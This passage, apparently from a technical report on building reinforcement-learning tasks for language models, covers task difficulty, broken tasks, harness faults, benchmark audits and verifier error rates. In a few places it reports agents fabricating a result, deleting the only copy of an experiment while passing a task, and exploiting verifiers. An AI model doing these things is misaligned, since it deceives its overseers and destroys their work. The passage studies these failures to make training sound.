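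Tasks with a pass rate of 70 percent have a reward variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, more than ten times the variance at a pass rate of 2 percent, so a lack of training signal can't justify retiring them. A better reason is that their pass rate can rise by only 30 more percentage points, and the same rollouts might achieve more on harder tasks. A laboratory with few harder tasks would do well to keep the old ones longer.

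Reflection's general rule is stricter about low pass rates, since most attempts in any group score zero on a task with a pass rate of 2 percent. The company could be this strict because it collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million. Its rule for search questions compares two models because a question that the weaker model answers correctly more often than the stronger one may have a wrong reference answer. Read literally, this rule keeps questions that neither model ever solves, so it needs a separate check that each question is solvable.

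The band for gpu-train-debug applies to the average over all tasks, and the verifier gives partial credit. If every rollout on every task earned 0.67, the set would fall within the band, but all the advantages would be zero. The same average could come from a set in which two-thirds of the tasks are always solved and the rest are never solved. A target for the average therefore needs a second target for how much rewards vary within each task.

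### Experiments with easy, medium and hard tasks

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, tested which tenth of a task set is best for training. They used five attempts per problem to estimate the difficulty of the 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems in the GSM8K training set. They trained separate copies of each model with GRPO on the easiest tenth, a tenth near the median, the hardest tenth or a random tenth. The table shows the gains in test accuracy, in percentage points.

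| Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave every model its largest gain. For the first three models, 30 to 40 percent of training steps on the hardest problems had rollouts with different rewards, compared with 4 to 8 percent on the easiest. Across models and subsets, the share of steps with differing rewards explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains. Llama started from a much lower score, so even its easiest problems produced some failures, and the choice of subset mattered less.

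Training on the hardest tenth of the problems beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5 points, a much smaller margin than its lead over the easiest tenth. The paper's other evidence is more limited. A second experiment tested tracking objects as they are swapped, and a tenth of its training set was only 12 problems. On a harder mathematics competition, the copy of Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest problems solved 6 of 15 questions within eight attempts, while the untrained model solved 5.

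*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* seems to contradict this. Its small models gained least from problems they had failed in all eight attempts, and adding these to the easy and medium problems gave worse results than training on the easy and medium problems alone. But another comparison in the same paper supports using harder problems. The researchers first trained on problems that a model had solved at least once in two attempts, then widened the set to those it had solved at least once in four and in eight attempts. Performance almost always improved as harder problems were added.

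The two papers use "hard" for different pass rates. Pikus and colleagues use it for the bottom tenth of a fairly easy set, which the models still sometimes solved during training. The other paper uses it for tasks with no success in eight attempts. Both results fit the rule that harder tasks help as long as the model sometimes solves them.

In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tested whether training should move toward harder problems over time. They divided GSM8K into five bands by pass rate and reselected the problems in each band as the model changed. One set of runs stayed in the middle band, while the other moved through all five, from easiest to hardest. The table shows test accuracy over three random seeds.

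| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Middle band throughout | 64.5% ± 0.2 |
| Easy to hard, up to the fourth band | 65.9% ± 0.8 |
| Easy to hard, up to the fifth band | 64.1% ± 0.5 |

The best result is only 1.4 points above that of the fixed middle band. Only one of the two kinds of run begins with easy problems, so they differ in more than their final difficulty. The hardest band always comes last, so the drop may partly reflect its place in the sequence.

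*Table-r1* (2025) found no advantage in separating tasks by difficulty. It trained a model to answer questions about tables by writing code. A task counted as easy if another model's code gave the right answer, medium if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and hard if it failed to compile. Training on any one group for 2,200 steps gave worse results than training on a random mixture of all three, which reached 76.5 percent. Easy and medium tasks together reached 75.5 percent. The groups held 7,500, 3,500 and 2,300 tasks, so each also offered less variety than the full set.

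A random mixture of tasks is therefore a strong baseline. The evidence is stronger for removing tasks that models almost always or almost never solve than for targeting any particular range of success rates in between. All these experiments used models that are small by 2026 standards, on tasks with a single short answer to check, so they don't settle how to choose tasks that take hundreds of actions.

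### How headroom runs out

A problem set that is mostly too hard for a model can become mostly too easy within a month of training. At the start of Beam's reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved about 10 percent of its competitive-programming problems, which ranged from trivial to national-olympiad level. By the end it reliably solved about 70 percent. The whole run, across all subjects, took four weeks and more than 100 million rollouts.

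Beam's search questions from InfoSeek, an automated pipeline, were also useful early in development but largely too easy by the end of training. Reflection added a harder set of software tasks 83 percent of the way through the run. Beam's DeepSWE score rose from 35 percent shortly before this change to 41 percent at the end. Without a comparison run on the old tasks, nobody can say how much the harder set contributed.

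Difficulty estimates also go out of date before a problem set is exhausted. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through training, with 32 attempts per problem at each checkpoint. The overall ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable, but many problems moved between difficulty bands. An estimate made before training can therefore support a rough ordering, but it does not reliably predict which problems will have a pass rate near 0.5 a week later. Some of the movement is noise, since two 32-attempt measurements of an unchanged problem with a pass rate of 0.5 will differ by at least 0.125 about 38 percent of the time.

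A wide spread of difficulty delays the problem. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a "smooth gradient," and another suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent. The model learns first from the tasks it can sometimes solve, and then starts to solve some of the tasks it always failed. This works only if the tasks share skills, which a third interviewee also asked for. For example, learning to repair `median` may help the model fix a harder bug in the same library, but it probably won't help it prepare a tax return.

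### Generating harder tasks

Asking a language model for harder tasks does not reliably produce them. *K2-Horizon* reports that simply asking for hard science questions had little effect. It worked better to have a smaller model attempt each batch, tell the model writing the questions which ones the smaller model had solved, and ask for a harder batch. The writing model also had to consider whether an expert could answer from general knowledge alone.

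AutoGym controls difficulty through settings that determine how many steps and sources a task involves, how much information the request leaves out, and how many misleading records the environment contains. It writes a blueprint with the solution, the required data and the conditions for success before it builds the environment and the verifier.

In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether vendors in Asia are "hitting the mark this quarter." The model must find the relevant delivery records, compute the on-time rate and look up the required rate in a policy table. The table also contains a lower threshold for a different measure, and the delivery records fill more than one page of results. The correct answer is no, because 78 of 96 deliveries (81.25 percent) were on time and the policy requires 90 percent.

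Noronha and colleagues generated one set of office tasks with low settings and another with higher ones. They compared both sets with tasks written by human experts and tasks from an earlier generator, Agent World Model. Two models attempted every task eight times. A task is hard if its mean score is below 0.30, medium if it is from 0.30 to 0.80, and easy if it is above 0.80. Each cell gives the percentages of hard, medium and easy tasks.

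| Task set | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 21.5 / 12.4 / 66.1 | 40 / 20 / 40 |
| Agent World Model | 4 / 6 / 90 | 9 / 13 / 78 |
| AutoGym, low settings | 10 / 34.7 / 55.3 | 33.4 / 40.5 / 26.1 |
| AutoGym, higher settings | 39 / 10 / 51 | 70 / 17 / 13 |

The higher settings made the tasks harder but reduced the share of medium-difficulty tasks for both models. For Claude Opus 4.6, that share fell from 34.7 to 10 percent, and about half the tasks remained easy. A trainer who wants mixed results in most groups would do better with the low settings, unless many of the hard tasks still produce an occasional success.

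AutoGym can also adjust its settings automatically. It measures the target model's success rate on each skill, then makes tasks easier where the rate is below 0.30 and harder where it is above 0.80. It limits each change so that the settings don't swing back and forth. In one test, gpt-oss-120b often failed at reasoning about dates and schedules, so AutoGym produced 92 tasks on this. Of these tasks, 41 percent were hard or medium for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

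There is still little evidence that such tasks improve a model. An 8-billion-parameter model earned steadily more reward over 500 training steps on 600 AutoGym instruction-following tasks, but this does not show whether it also improved on other tasks.

### Real and apparent difficulty

A low pass rate doesn't show why a model fails. If a builder hid the request to repair `median` in three pages of irrelevant correspondence, the pass rate might fall even though the repair stayed the same. Noronha and colleagues call such difficulty "cosmetic" and find that models of similar ability usually solve these tasks anyway. AutoGym's vague requests differ because they omit facts that the model must then find. The system records each omitted fact and checks that the environment contains it.

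Defects can also make a task look hard. After three rounds of repair, the share of hard tasks in AutoGym's more difficult set fell from 57 to 39 percent. The set shrank from 350 to 280 tasks, but the number of easy tasks rose from about 105 to 143. At least 38 tasks had therefore looked medium or hard only because of defects.

A task with a guessable answer can have a pass rate within any of the accepted ranges and still be worthless. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass rate of 25 percent, and 90 percent of its groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. The rewards then reinforce lucky guesses. Reflection removed yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, questions with only a few possible answers, and questions whose answers were unusually common across the whole pool, such as 0, 1 or π. The stated concern was that a model trained on these questions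 learns to guess in its reasoning instead of deriving the answer. A separate filter removed questions that the initial model often solved with a low thinking budget.

A leaked answer makes a task look easier than it is. In an early version of gpu-train-debug, descriptive data in the prompt revealed the answers, and a simple keyword rule earned a perfect mean reward of 1.000. After Sagtani and Garg removed the leaks, the same rule earned 0.296. Running a trivial program like this is an easy way to test whether a high pass rate reflects skill.

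Long arithmetic lowers the pass rate because small errors accumulate. A model that performs each step correctly 98 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without error only 36 percent of the time. A calculator would raise that seemingly ideal pass rate to nearly 100 percent. Reflection therefore told its generator of university mathematics questions to make them difficult through depth of reasoning rather than heavy notation or large numbers. The generator also had to solve each question and revise any that it could solve in one or two lines.

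Across its factory's first several hundred tasks, the *K2-Horizon* team consistently found that agents solved tasks that had few possible answers or could be done with an exact formula, a single library call, or a textbook method on small inputs. Agents failed when a task combined several concepts, depended on an exception that the obvious method gets wrong, or required a representation that ruled out trying every possibility. The team counted a task as easy, regardless of its pass rate, if every successful attempt relied on such brute force. It preferred problems that an expert in the field could solve within minutes on a computer, so that the difficulty lay in the science rather than the programming.

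Agents also failed at tasks that required a large structured output, but this may be the same arithmetic problem. If a model gets each of 40 fields right 95 percent of the time and the verifier requires all of them, the pass rate is only 13 percent. A builder can check this by scoring each field separately. If the errors are scattered, the task mostly measures consistency, but repeated errors in the same few fields suggest a missing skill.

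### Whether headroom is enough

Sagtani and Garg used gpu-train-debug to measure what reinforcement learning adds after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,200 tasks with perfect answers, then ran 60 steps of GRPO. They trained a second copy with GRPO alone. The table shows mean rewards on a set of hard tasks and on new variants of the task types.

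| Training | Hard tasks | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

After fine-tuning, 17.2 points of headroom remained on the hard tasks and 14.5 on the new variants. The main comparisons covered the two task categories where the researchers expected gains. In those comparisons, GRPO added 0.22 points on the hard tasks and 0.33 on the new variants, but only the gain on the new variants was statistically distinguishable from zero.

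Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining errors were mostly systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks without a perfect score, the fine-tuned model earned the same reward in all three test attempts. If a model always gets three of four fields right and misses the same one, its headroom is 0.25 but its reward never varies. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees some variance, but with partial credit an average reward in that range does not.

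This explanation may be incomplete. Rewards did vary on the other 65 tasks, and GRPO alone gained only 1.6 of the 69 available points on the hard tasks. The short run, with a low learning rate and 7,680 rollouts in total, may have limited both results. The perfect demonstrations also favored supervised fine-tuning, and the experiment used one small model and one random seed.

A builder can measure this variation before training without extra rollouts, because those used to estimate the mean reward also show how much rewards differ within each task. The measurement should use the model that reinforcement learning will start from. Sagtani and Garg set their band of 0.60 to 0.75 using GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 0.676. Their own model scored 0.309 on the hard tasks before fine-tuning and 0.828 after it.

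## Telling a broken task from a hard one

A task is hard for a model when the model fails because it lacks skill. A task is broken when a competent attempt that follows the instruction cannot reliably earn the reward. A task can be both, so an error in the model's work does not prove that the task is sound.

Under a rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a failure is the model's fault if the model misreads a clear requirement, runs out of time because of an inefficient strategy, or fails to use a standard technique that the instruction reasonably leaves unstated. The task is at fault if the model would have to guess what the hidden tests check, even if the model's solution has other flaws.

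### Seven causes of failure

An attempt at the `median` repair could fail for any of seven reasons.

| Cause | How it could affect the `median` task | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | The model averages the first and last numbers instead of the two middle ones. | An expert can point to the error in the attempt. |
| Ambiguous or incomplete instruction | A test checks the result for an empty list, which the instruction never mentions. | Attempts make different reasonable choices, and only one choice passes. |
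| Impossible task | The library needs a settings file that the builder left out of the container. | The reference solution fails too, or every attempt stops at the same missing item. |
| Wrong reference answer | The builder recorded 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4. | Independent solvers agree on a different answer. |
| Verifier that rejects right answers | The tests call a helper function, `middle_pair`, that the instruction never mentions. | Error messages concern names or formats instead of wrong values. |
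| Harness fault | The harness does not restore the library's files between rollouts. | Results depend on the order of the rollouts or on how busy the servers are. |
| Too little time or memory | The harness stops the tests after one second, but they take two seconds to start. | Attempts end at the limit, and more succeed when the builder raises it. |

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such causes in 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which models operate websites and desktop programs. They judged 15.3 percent of the failure verdicts to be wrong, either because the verifier had rejected a successful attempt (10.7 percent of runs) or because the task was broken (4.7 percent). Another 3.3 percent remained unclear. One task asked for a computer's battery level, but the virtual machine had no battery data. In another, the model's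 web search led to an error and then to a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated programs.

The share of wrong verdicts was 21.7 percent for two of the benchmarks, WebArena and AssistantBench. It was zero for WorkArena, which checks records in business software, but with only 24 runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 percent.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) grades defects by severity, from those that make a task impossible to those that affect only some valid strategies. A milder defect can leave the pass rate above zero, so a builder who inspects only tasks with no successes will miss it.

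Failures caused by time limits are hard to classify, because the limit may be too short or the model may have used its time poorly. Raising the limit helps to show which explanation is right. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models rebuilt industrial software from written specifications. One model's circuit simulator got none of ten circuits right after 100 turns, but the model passed the task when it had 200. Doubling the budget did not help the same model with a program for designing logic circuits, so the cause of that failure remained unclear.

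### Harness faults

A fault in the harness can spoil many tasks at once. In Auriel W's example, the customer database returns out-of-date records because a faulty cache, which stores recent results, serves old data when the system is busy. The model may update a record, read it again and find the old value. A builder can detect this fault by comparing each write with the next read, and by checking whether failures become more common as more rollouts run at once.

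If the harness does not fully reset the environment, changes from one rollout carry over to the next, and the model gains or loses reward for things it did not do in that attempt. A successful `median` repair left in place would let the next rollout pass without any work, while a leftover bad edit could make a correct repair fail. An empty solution should earn nothing, so running one right after a successful rollout exposes a leftover repair.

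A silent timeout occurs when a tool takes too long and the harness returns a default value instead of an error. Because the model receives no sign of the failure, it learns that the action always succeeds at once and never learns to retry.

Liu and colleagues found related faults in their own harness. Requests timed out after about six minutes without data, but one model's longest turns took up to half an hour. The model's first runs therefore ended without any code, which looked like a lack of ability. The team had also set a limit on output length in a field that the model's provider accepted but ignored.

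Auriel W's rule of thumb is that an environment failure rate above 5 percent points to a problem with the harness, not the model. The figure comes from experience, not from data. It is a sensible warning threshold, but a rate below 5 percent is not necessarily safe. If the harness ruins 5 percent of rollouts at random, a task that the model would otherwise solve 90 percent of the time now fails in 14.5 percent of rollouts, and the harness alone causes almost a third of those failures. On a task with a true pass rate of 5 percent, it alone causes fewer than 1 in 300 failures.

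Concentrated faults are worse than random ones. An average fault rate of 5 percent could mean that 50 of 1,000 tasks always fail, so builders should count environment failures separately for each task and tool. Longer rollouts are also more likely to contain a fault. If each tool call has a 0.1 percent chance of a fault, about 5 percent of rollouts with 50 calls and 39 percent of rollouts with 500 calls will contain one.

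Auriel W also advises that a harness should raise an error immediately and trainers should exclude the affected rollouts. Losing a rollout does less harm than training on a corrupted one. Liu and colleagues excluded 37 of 215 runs (17 percent) because those runs ended in connection or quota errors. That rate is far above 5 percent, but failures the builder can recognize and remove need not distort the results.

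### How selecting for difficulty selects for defects

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks are broken and always fail, 300 are hard, with a pass rate of 5 percent, and 600 have a pass rate of 50 percent. A sound task fails all *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so among the tasks with no success, the share of broken ones is

100 / (100 + 300 × 0.95^*n* + 600 × 0.5^*n*).

| Attempts per task | Broken tasks with no success | Sound tasks with no success | Share broken |
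|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 282 | 26% |
| 8 | 100 | 201 | 33% |
| 16 | 100 | 132 | 43% |
| 32 | 100 | 58 | 63% |
| 64 | 100 | 11 | 90% |

In the original set, 10 percent of the tasks are broken. If a builder runs the model four times on each task and keeps the tasks it never solves, believing them to be the hardest, 26 percent of the kept tasks are broken. With 64 attempts per task, the share rises to 90 percent, because by then the model has solved almost every sound task at least once. Selecting for difficulty this way therefore also selects for defects, and using more attempts to measure difficulty more carefully increases the share of broken tasks.

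Discarding every task with no success avoids this but loses sound tasks. The builder would throw away 244 of the 300 hard tasks after four attempts, but only 11 after 64. Extra attempts can therefore help the builder keep hard tasks, but the builder needs another kind of evidence to judge a task that still has no success.

Models sometimes pass broken tasks, although the example assumes they never do. Suppose the tests require a function name that the model happens to choose in 10 percent of its attempts. The model then has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. The task looks hard but usable, and training on it rewards the model for choosing that name.

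In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 639 tasks from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The tasks averaged 33 ordinary attempts each, and on 125 of them no attempt honestly succeeded. The researchers checked these 125 tasks for defects in a fixed order and assigned each task to the first category that applied.

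| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults cause at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Only an exploit of the verifier passes | 4 |
| The reference solution passes and no defect above applies | 78 |
| The evidence does not show that the task is solvable | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 tasks, or 21 percent, were therefore defective. If the 21 unresolved tasks were defective too, the share would be 38 percent. Some of the other 78 may also have defects that a passing reference solution does not reveal.

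These shares are lower than the 63 percent in the invented example with 32 attempts, probably because the benchmark's contributors tried to write tasks that leading models can't solve, so more of the sound tasks have pass rates near zero. The same records include 555 proposals that reviewers closed without accepting, most often because the task was too easy. But reviewers also turned down many tasks that models had failed, for reasons such as ambiguous instructions or faulty verifiers.

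### Running the reference and an empty solution

The easiest check is to run the reference solution and an empty solution several times. For command-line tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* requires full reward for the reference and none for the empty solution in each of five runs. Five runs can still miss unreliable tests. If the tests fail at random in 20 percent of runs, the reference has a 33 percent chance of passing all five.

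The runs should use the same limits and grading steps as training, because a solution that works on the builder's computer may fail under training conditions if a dependency is missing or the memory limit is tighter. Reflection ran the reference changes for its software tasks through its training pipeline, where the harness copies each change into a separate environment and tests it there.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues contrast two Terminal-Bench tasks that both have a pass rate of zero. In 33 attempts at `iron-codex`, models used a median of about 275,000 output tokens per failed attempt, and the reference solution passes, so the task may well be hard. All 18 attempts at `pipeline-tied-weights` ended in infrastructure failures before any substantial work, so they provide no evidence about the models' ability. Even a passing reference solution can be weak evidence, because 53 of the 78 tasks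 that survived the researchers' checks had only one recorded reference run.

### Concordant bugs and genuine failures

A reference solution can pass the verifier every time and still be wrong. *K2-Horizon* uses the term "concordant bug" for a mistake that the reference and the verifier share because both derive the answer in the same way. The reference then earns full reward, while every correct attempt earns nothing.

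For example, the builder of the `median` task might believe that the median of an even-length list is the higher of the two middle numbers. The reference solution would return 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and the tests would expect 3. A model that correctly returned 2.5 would fail, and rerunning the reference solution would not reveal the mistake because it would pass every time.

Concordant bugs, in which the reference and the verifier make the same mistake, were the leading cause of false zero scores in the *K2-Horizon* task factory. To guard against them, the team barred the reference and the verifier from sharing any code that derives the answer, and added a separate check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. If both wrongly give *x* = 3 as a solution of *x*² − 5*x* + 4 = 0, for example, substitution gives −2 instead of 0, which exposes the mistake.

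On one materials-science task, by contrast, all four attempts failed because the model made a real error. It had to convert a value from GPa⁻¹ (per gigapascal) to TPa⁻¹ (per terapascal). A terapascal is 1,000 gigapascals, so the model should have multiplied the value by 1,000, but it divided by 1,000 each time. A concordant bug would produce the same scores, so the team trusts a zero only after the expected answer has passed the substitution check.

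Liu and colleagues found a similar bug in reference answers they had generated by running the reference program. Their reference log for an industrial controller ran one cycle late, contradicting a worked example in the specification. Testing the program against its own output could not reveal the error, so the team noticed it only when three models produced identical logs that ran one cycle earlier. Their remedy is to include a test with expected values worked out by hand.

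The same team also solved every case with the method the specification prescribed and measured the error. In four places, the verifier required more accuracy than that method could deliver, so a model that followed the specification perfectly would have failed.

### Blind solvers and agreement against the reference

Someone who has seen the reference solution may not notice what the instruction leaves out. For tasks based on proofs in machine-learning theory, the *K2-Horizon* pipeline uses a "cold solver," a model that attempts each task from its text alone and reports missing assumptions and ambiguous wording. The pipeline then adds the missing statement or makes the intended reading explicit. In the task factory, the model that wrote a task is poorly suited to judge it, so a second model that has not seen the first one's work reviews each finished task.

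The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one review of software tasks in which Reflection also hid the reference solution from the model judges. The judges considered whether the visible material determined every tested requirement, whether the tests enforced the requested behavior, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. They answered each question three times, and a single unfavorable answer was enough to reject the task. This rule also rejects sound tasks. If each of the nine answers had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrongly unfavorable, the review would reject 37 percent of sound tasks.

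When several solvers agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference may be wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models gave the same foreign-currency amounts, which differed from the reference. The reference contained a scale factor that the specification never defined.

In another case, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The program that generated the reference had repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring it, but the grading code had not. Models can also share a mistake, as in the unit conversion. Agreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show which answer follows from the instruction.

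Reflection used such disagreements to filter its web-search questions. If the same answer appeared in several rollouts but differed from the reference, a judge checked both answers against the question. If the alternative fit better, the reference was probably wrong. If both fit, the question was underspecified, and if neither fit, the question contradicted itself. Reflection dropped the question in all three cases.

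For science questions, Reflection also looked for equivalent answers that had received different grades. For example, when the reference answer was 3.5 m/s, judges were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. The company rewrote such questions to state the units, precision and any constants.

Comparing a strong model's pass rate with a weak model's can also expose a wrong reference answer, but it takes many attempts. If both models have a true pass rate of 0.5 and each makes eight attempts, the supposedly stronger one will score lower in 40 percent of comparisons.

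A single legitimate success by a strong model also shows that a task is solvable. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed in all of a set number of attempts, while acknowledging that this does not prove a task is defective. The rule removes many broken tasks, but it also removes sound ones that are too hard for the model.

### Reading the rollouts

Reading the rollouts takes more effort than the other checks, but it can show which part of a task is at fault. The *K2-Horizon* task factory labels each attempt with a cause, such as a correct answer that the verifier rejected, an ambiguous instruction, a timeout or a tool error, and then looks for patterns. If every attempt misreads the same clause, the clause is probably ambiguous, and if they all give the same "wrong" answer, the verifier may be wrong.

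The factory repairs a broken task and then measures its difficulty again. It never counts infrastructure failures as difficulty. When the verifier rejects a correct answer, the factory first corrects the instruction and then how formats are handled, but it never lowers the scientific standard.

Reflection automated part of this work for its software tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes "task-health judges," models that examined groups in which every rollout had failed to determine whether the cause was genuine difficulty, underspecified requirements, a broken environment or a grading failure. Reflection also searched for identical or nearly identical code changes that had received different grades. A difference in grades between identical changes is evidence of unreliable grading, even if nobody knows whether the changes are correct.

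An "ambiguity judge" that could inspect code and run programs checked software tasks for tests that accept only some of several reasonable solutions. It first searched the code, documentation and existing interfaces for anything that settled the apparent ambiguity, since an instruction need not repeat a convention that the project already follows. Where practical, it then wrote an alternative solution and ran the tests on it. For the defective `median` tests, such a judge could repair the function without adding `middle_pair`, and the tests would fail. That failure is stronger evidence of a broken task than an opinion about the wording, although someone must still confirm that the alternative solution is correct.

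### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Defects were common among the unsolved problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug repairs that OpenAI no longer uses. Each problem gives a model a description of a bug and the code of a real Python project, and hidden tests check the model's repair. OpenAI chose the 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three experts had reviewed each candidate.

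OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the defects they reported. The audit found serious defects in 59.4 percent of the problems, and these problems fall into three groups.

In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One problem from pylint, a tool that analyzes Python code, was to add support for type hints, but the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so valid solutions that used another name failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. The description of a problem from the mathematics library SymPy covered one bug in a function, but the original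 change fixed three, and the tests checked all three. Another 5.1 percent of the problems had other defects.

This figure is high partly because of how OpenAI selected the problems. About 82 problems are defective, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark if every problem outside the audit is sound. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so defects could account for most of the best model's failures.

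OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer coding tasks, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In that audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27 percent of all public tasks), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken (34 percent).

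### How reliably people and models identify the cause

The SWE-Bench Pro audit also compared how the engineers and the agents explained defects. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74 percent of the categories the agents flagged. They differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent.

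Models often disagree with one another as well. Dong and colleagues gave two model judges the same instructions and records, and the judges differed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 runs. Two groups of people reviewed those 74 runs and 30 others, so the final labels for the remaining 46 are based only on the models' agreement. In the Terminal-Bench study by Lue Chee Lip and colleagues, a panel of model judges, by majority vote, matched human labels on 41 of 53 disputed attempts.

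Locating the exact mistake is harder still. Rahman, Kim and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first wrong step in long runs (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026). The best model found it in 26.8 percent of software runs and 32.3 percent of computer-use runs. Human annotators agreed on the step with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A small model the researchers trained for the task did better than all six. These low figures probably understate how useful models are for spotting broken tasks, since a builder doesn't always need the exact step to see that a task is broken.

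A judge's high score on a test of this skill can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that judges trained on one set of labels scored at least 99.7 percent by learning a superficial cue. Adding task-related reasoning after the error lowered those scores by 31 to 99 points, while judges without this training lost at most 9.

People can be too quick to blame the model. Liu and colleagues found 28 defects in their verifiers, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model for the discrepancy. The result of running a reference or alternative solution depends less on first impressions than a judge's opinion of a rollout does, so it should carry more weight.

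### Why a perfect score needs the same inquiry

Defects can also raise a pass rate. If 27.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, as the agents in OpenAI's audit found, a model that solves every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6 percent. Leading models reached 80.3 percent, so they must have passed some broken tasks. This is partly because some tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass.

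Knowledge of the solution from earlier training can also make a broken task look sound. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A builder who looked only at the pass rate would miss the flaw, but a model without that knowledge would have to guess the name.

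A successful run can also do harm that the verifier doesn't check for. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, but passed its task. In another passing run, the agent fabricated a result instead of computing it.

Several checks for a zero score also work for a perfect score. If an empty solution earns reward, either the verifier is faulty or the harness has not reset the environment. If a model can answer a search question without a search tool, the question does not test searching, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes such questions. Reflection also had a judge check successful command-line rollouts for exploits and environment problems such as missing tools. A model may succeed despite a missing tool, but the same problem can make its other attempts fail.

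## When the verifier is wrong: false acceptances and false rejections

How much a verifier's errors harm training depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Some training runs lose little performance even when the verifier is wrong 30 percent of the time, while others collapse under a verifier that makes few mistakes at the start.

### When reward tracks true performance

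The true reward of an attempt is the score it would get if it were judged correctly against the task's intent. A verifier's reward tracks true performance if training that raises the verifier's average reward also raises the average true reward.

A verifier's rewards don't have to equal the true scores, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. A verifier that gave every attempt exactly half its true score would produce the same advantages as a perfect one. A verifier does harm when it changes the ranking of attempts or the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores.

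In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly. A model names the features that led an access-control policy to allow or block an action, and a program works out the correct features from the policy. One flawed verifier could not tell a few closely related features apart, but it preferred the worse of two explanations in only 3 percent of comparisons. The model's true score rose from 0.731 to 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs with this verifier, and to 0.838 and 0.905 with the exact verifier. The researchers count this kind of error as harmless, although two runs can't rule out a modest loss.

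What counts as an error depends on the builder's intent. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that, in a sample of 2,000 responses from a small mathematics model, 26.28 percent of those with a correct answer had flawed reasoning, as judged by Anthropic's model Claude. Accepting these flawed responses is correct if the builder only wants correct answers, but a false positive if the task is meant to teach valid reasoning.

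### The two error rates and J

The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a right one. In the `median` example, the verifier accepted one of the five wrong attempts and all three right ones, so the measured FPR is 0.2 and the measured FNR is 0.

Suppose that errors are random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is right or wrong. A right attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

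*J* = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. If the true pass rate is *p*, the average reward over all attempts is FPR + *Jp*. Subtracting this from the average reward of each kind of attempt gives

right attempts: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + *Jp*) = *J*(1 − *p*)

wrong attempts: FPR − (FPR + *Jp*) = −*Jp*.

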